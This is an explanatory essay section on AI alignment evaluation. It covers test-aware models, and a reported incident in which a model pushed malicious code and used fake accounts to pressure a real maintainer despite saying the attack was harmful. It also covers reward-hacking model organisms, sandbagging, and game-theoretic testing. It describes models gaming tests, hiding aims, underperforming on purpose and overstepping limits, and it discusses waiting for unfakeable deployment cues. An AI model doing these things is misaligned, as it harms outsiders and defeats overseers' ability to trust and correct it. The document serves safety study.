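A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour substantially. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When one extra line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

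Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on a larger set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws, and peralice thinks it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Its low cheating rate on honeypots may therefore partly reflect its skill at spotting them. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

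Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described a tool that simulates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that none of the models they tested could reliably tell the tool's scenarios from real use. That result may not last as models improve. In another UK AISI experiment, from April 2026, an agent in a sealed-off test environment identified the organisation running it and its human operator, despite the researchers' precautions against this.

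### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026 a UK AISI security exercise went wrong in much the same way as the Anthropic exercises discussed earlier. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model affected people or organisations outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation.

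If the model had simply been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. Models working on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from that. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it questions about the situation.

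With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

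An evaluator who had interviewed Mythos 5 about its values might well have approved it. Its answers were right, but a model that would attack was about as likely to give them as one that wouldn't. Their likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, which made them weak evidence of how the model would act. They were better evidence of competence, because they showed that the model could recognise the harm. This makes its conduct look worse, since ignorance is no longer a good excuse.

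Stated values can still be useful evidence if someone has shown that they predict what a particular model does on a particular kind of task. Without that, a developer can't replace tests of conduct with a questionnaire or with the model's agreement to a list of principles. Stated values and conduct may differ most when a task is long and difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training might carry over well to direct questions and less well to such tasks, although they lacked the information about training needed to check.

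The model often had poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In some answers it cited timestamps from 2026 as evidence of an artificial environment, although it was released in June 2026. The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

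The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2% of runs. The newer models suspected this much more often, so their lower rates may overstate the improvement.

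Either better training or better recognition of tests would produce the newer models' results. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation. More runs of the same exercises wouldn't settle which explanation is right. Researchers would need exercises that the newer models can't recognise, or a way to stop the models from acting on a suspicion that they are being tested.

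A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even though the model might have behaved better if it had believed the situation was real. A model that attacks whenever it believes nobody is real is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. Models have claimed that real people were not real, and OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal real-world traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation.

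### Tests that look the same as real tasks

If a system can't tell tests from real tasks, it can't save its bad behaviour for the real ones. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study how much someone could learn by exploiting this. Their decision-maker wants an AI to do a task but doesn't know whether it is aligned. She can't punish it or restrict what it can do. She can only simulate the task beforehand and make sure the AI doesn't know whether it is in a simulation, partly by preventing it from remembering earlier rounds.

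A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose an AI faces 99 tests followed by one real task, all of which look identical to it, and it never remembers the previous ones. If it misbehaves in a test, it doesn't get the real task. All it wants is to misbehave on the real task. If it could recognise that task, it would pass every test and then misbehave for certain. Because it can't, it has to choose one probability x of misbehaving and use it every time, so its chance of success is

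(1 − x)⁹⁹ × x.

This peaks at only about 0.4%, when x is 1%. With that x, the AI has a 63% chance of failing at least one test. Chen and colleagues call this effect "screening".

Testing can also change how a misaligned AI behaves after it passes. Suppose behaving well on the real task is worth a tenth as much to the AI as misbehaving there. With nine or more tests, its best plan is to behave well every time, including on the real task, because if it ever misbehaved it would probably lose the chance to do that task. The decision-maker still wouldn't know that the AI was misaligned, but on this task that wouldn't matter. Chen and colleagues call this disciplining, and they prove that with enough tests the decision-maker can screen or discipline the AI as effectively as she likes.

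This justifies trust differently from the calculation at the start of the section, where a misaligned system that never slipped made the tests worthless. Here the system can't tell the tests from the real task, so it can avoid slipping in tests only by also behaving well on the real task.

The result depends heavily on that last condition. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that an agent that can tell testing from deployment could hide its intentions during testing to get deployed. The condition doesn't have to hold perfectly. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works when the AI gets partial information about whether the task is real. But some clues might be nearly conclusive. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 examined a website's security certificate and argued that no simulation could have a genuine one. It was wrong, but a more careful system might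 wait for evidence that testers can't fake.

The AI also has to forget earlier conversations. A language model doesn't usually remember one conversation in the next, but many agents keep notes, and a user may want an assistant that remembers her. Removing the AI's memory would make the tests harder to game, but it would also make the AI worse at its job.

Another condition is that people recognise misbehaviour when it happens in a test. If they miss subtly bad financial advice, for example, the AI can give it in both tests and real tasks without consequences.

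There must also be enough tests relative to the number of real opportunities to misbehave. If 99 real tasks followed the 99 tests in the example above, and the AI needed to misbehave on only one real task to succeed, its best chance of success would rise from 0.4% to 25%. A widely used assistant may handle millions of real tasks, so a few thousand tests would do little to discourage it from misbehaving on one of those tasks.

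Finally, the disciplining result assumes that the decision-maker commits to a testing plan. A developer that has come to expect good behaviour may be tempted to save money by testing less. Chen and colleagues find that screening works even without such a commitment, but that testing then helps only if the AI has imperfect recall.

### Searching inside the model

Evidence from a model's internals might reveal aims that the model never shows in tests. Researchers check how well this works by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking other people to find it.

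In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to seek high scores from the program that rated its answers during training, even where the program's ratings were mistaken. For example, the program supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit its aim. They then gave four teams three days to investigate the model, without telling them what was wrong with it.

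The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. But this doesn't show that examining internals was enough, because the successful teams also talked to the model and searched its training data. Some of that data described the program's mistaken preferences in plain language. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, there might be no such description to find.

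Automated investigators have done less well. Later in 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent look for the same hidden aim, and it succeeded in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%.

AuditBench, a collection of 56 models released in 2026, tests this on a wider range of problems. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't confess to it when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that questioned the model from outside in varied ways. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. The behaviour was harder to find when researchers had planted it by training the model on examples rather than on documents describing it, and harder still when they had trained the model more thoroughly not to confess.

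These success rates matter because a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a hidden aim had there been one. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a system is aligned, and the search wrongly reports a hidden aim in 5% of aligned systems. If the search would find a hidden aim 75% of the time, finding nothing raises her belief to about 97%. At 42%, her belief rises to just under 94%, and at 13%, to about 91%. Even at 42%, she would learn more from the search than from 1,000 clean tests of a system that never slips when tested.

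An evaluator can't simply apply detection rates for planted aims to real ones. People searching for a planted aim know there is probably something to find, and the researchers who planted it chose an aim they could describe. A real misaligned system may have several vague aims, or habits like Mythos 5's biased reasoning that don't amount to an aim. Repeating the search won't help much if every attempt uses the same tools and misses the same things.

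Examining a model's internals also helps with the narrower problem of evaluation awareness. Researchers can try to suppress the activity that represents "this is a test" and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. It also ran experiments of this kind on Mythos Preview. If behaviour got much worse, that would be a strong warning. If it stayed the same, the model might behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or the researchers might have suppressed the wrong activity or only part of the right one.

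Evidence from a model's internals can also make a bad result more worrying. The Mythos 5 card reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware it was breaking rules at the time.

### When a system is too weak to do serious harm

Evaluators who can't show that a system is aligned can sometimes show that it couldn't do much harm if it were misaligned. Developers and governments make this argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The general form is:

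1. A system can cause a particular serious harm only if it can do certain tasks.
2. It fails at those tasks, even when evaluators try to get the best performance out of it.
3. Therefore it can't cause that harm, whatever its aims are.

This is an argument from inability. Like the pharmacist's checks in the dosing example, a system's inability limits the harm it could do if it were misaligned, but doesn't show that it is aligned. Trusting a program that can only sort photographs therefore requires very little evidence about its aims.

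Evaluators might get the first premise wrong by overlooking another way the system could cause the harm. A system that can't carry out a cyberattack by itself might still persuade a person to help, or use another program to do the difficult part.

The second premise requires tests that show what the system can do at its best, which is hard to measure even if the system isn't hiding anything. UK AISI found that standard tests limit how much computing power agents can use, and that raising the limit changes their measured ability. A low score shows only that the system didn't do the task under those conditions.

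A system that recognises tests might also fail them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of a game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried ten methods of identifying them. The second team couldn't reliably tell these models from honest ones. Training the models on a correct demonstration of the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. However, if the argument is that a system is safe because it lacks an ability, restoring hidden abilities matters more than identifying which models sandbagged, because evaluators then know what the model can do.

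Sandbagging is not a serious worry with a very weak system. To underperform deliberately, a system has to recognise the test and work out that a low score would serve its aims. If it can't do either, its low score is probably genuine.

Even a sound argument from inability stops working as systems improve. In 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Suppose a harmful operation requires handling tasks eight times as long as the current system can manage. If the doubling time is four months, that margin will be gone after three doublings, or one year. Better tools or more computing power could remove part of it sooner, without any change to the model. It would therefore make sense to give a safety case based on inability an expiry date.

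Developers sometimes make a relative version of the argument, that a new system is no more dangerous than one they have already accepted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It adds that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. This argument is only as strong as the earlier assessment. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the security incidents had made it less certain. Anyone who had accepted Opus 5 because of the comparison then had a reason to reassess it.

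The argument can fail for one kind of harm and still work for another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, says that weaknesses in the model limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts on novel biological weapons, and that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's research staff. But it doesn't describe the model as weak at cybersecurity, where Opus 5.5 matched or beat the company's earlier models on some or all of the reported tests.

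The argument also conflicts with the competence condition. People can trust a system with a task only if it is good at that task, and for some tasks the same ability makes it dangerous. A company that wants an agent to find and fix flaws in its software can't also rely on the agent being unable to find flaws to exploit. Such an agent may never be both capable enough to be worth using and too weak to do harm.

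Alignment tests provide weaker evidence as a system becomes more capable. A system too weak to recognise tests gives fairly reliable evidence about its aims, but its aims matter least at that stage. As it improves, it may become able to do serious harm at about the time when passing 1,000 tests no longer shows that it won't.
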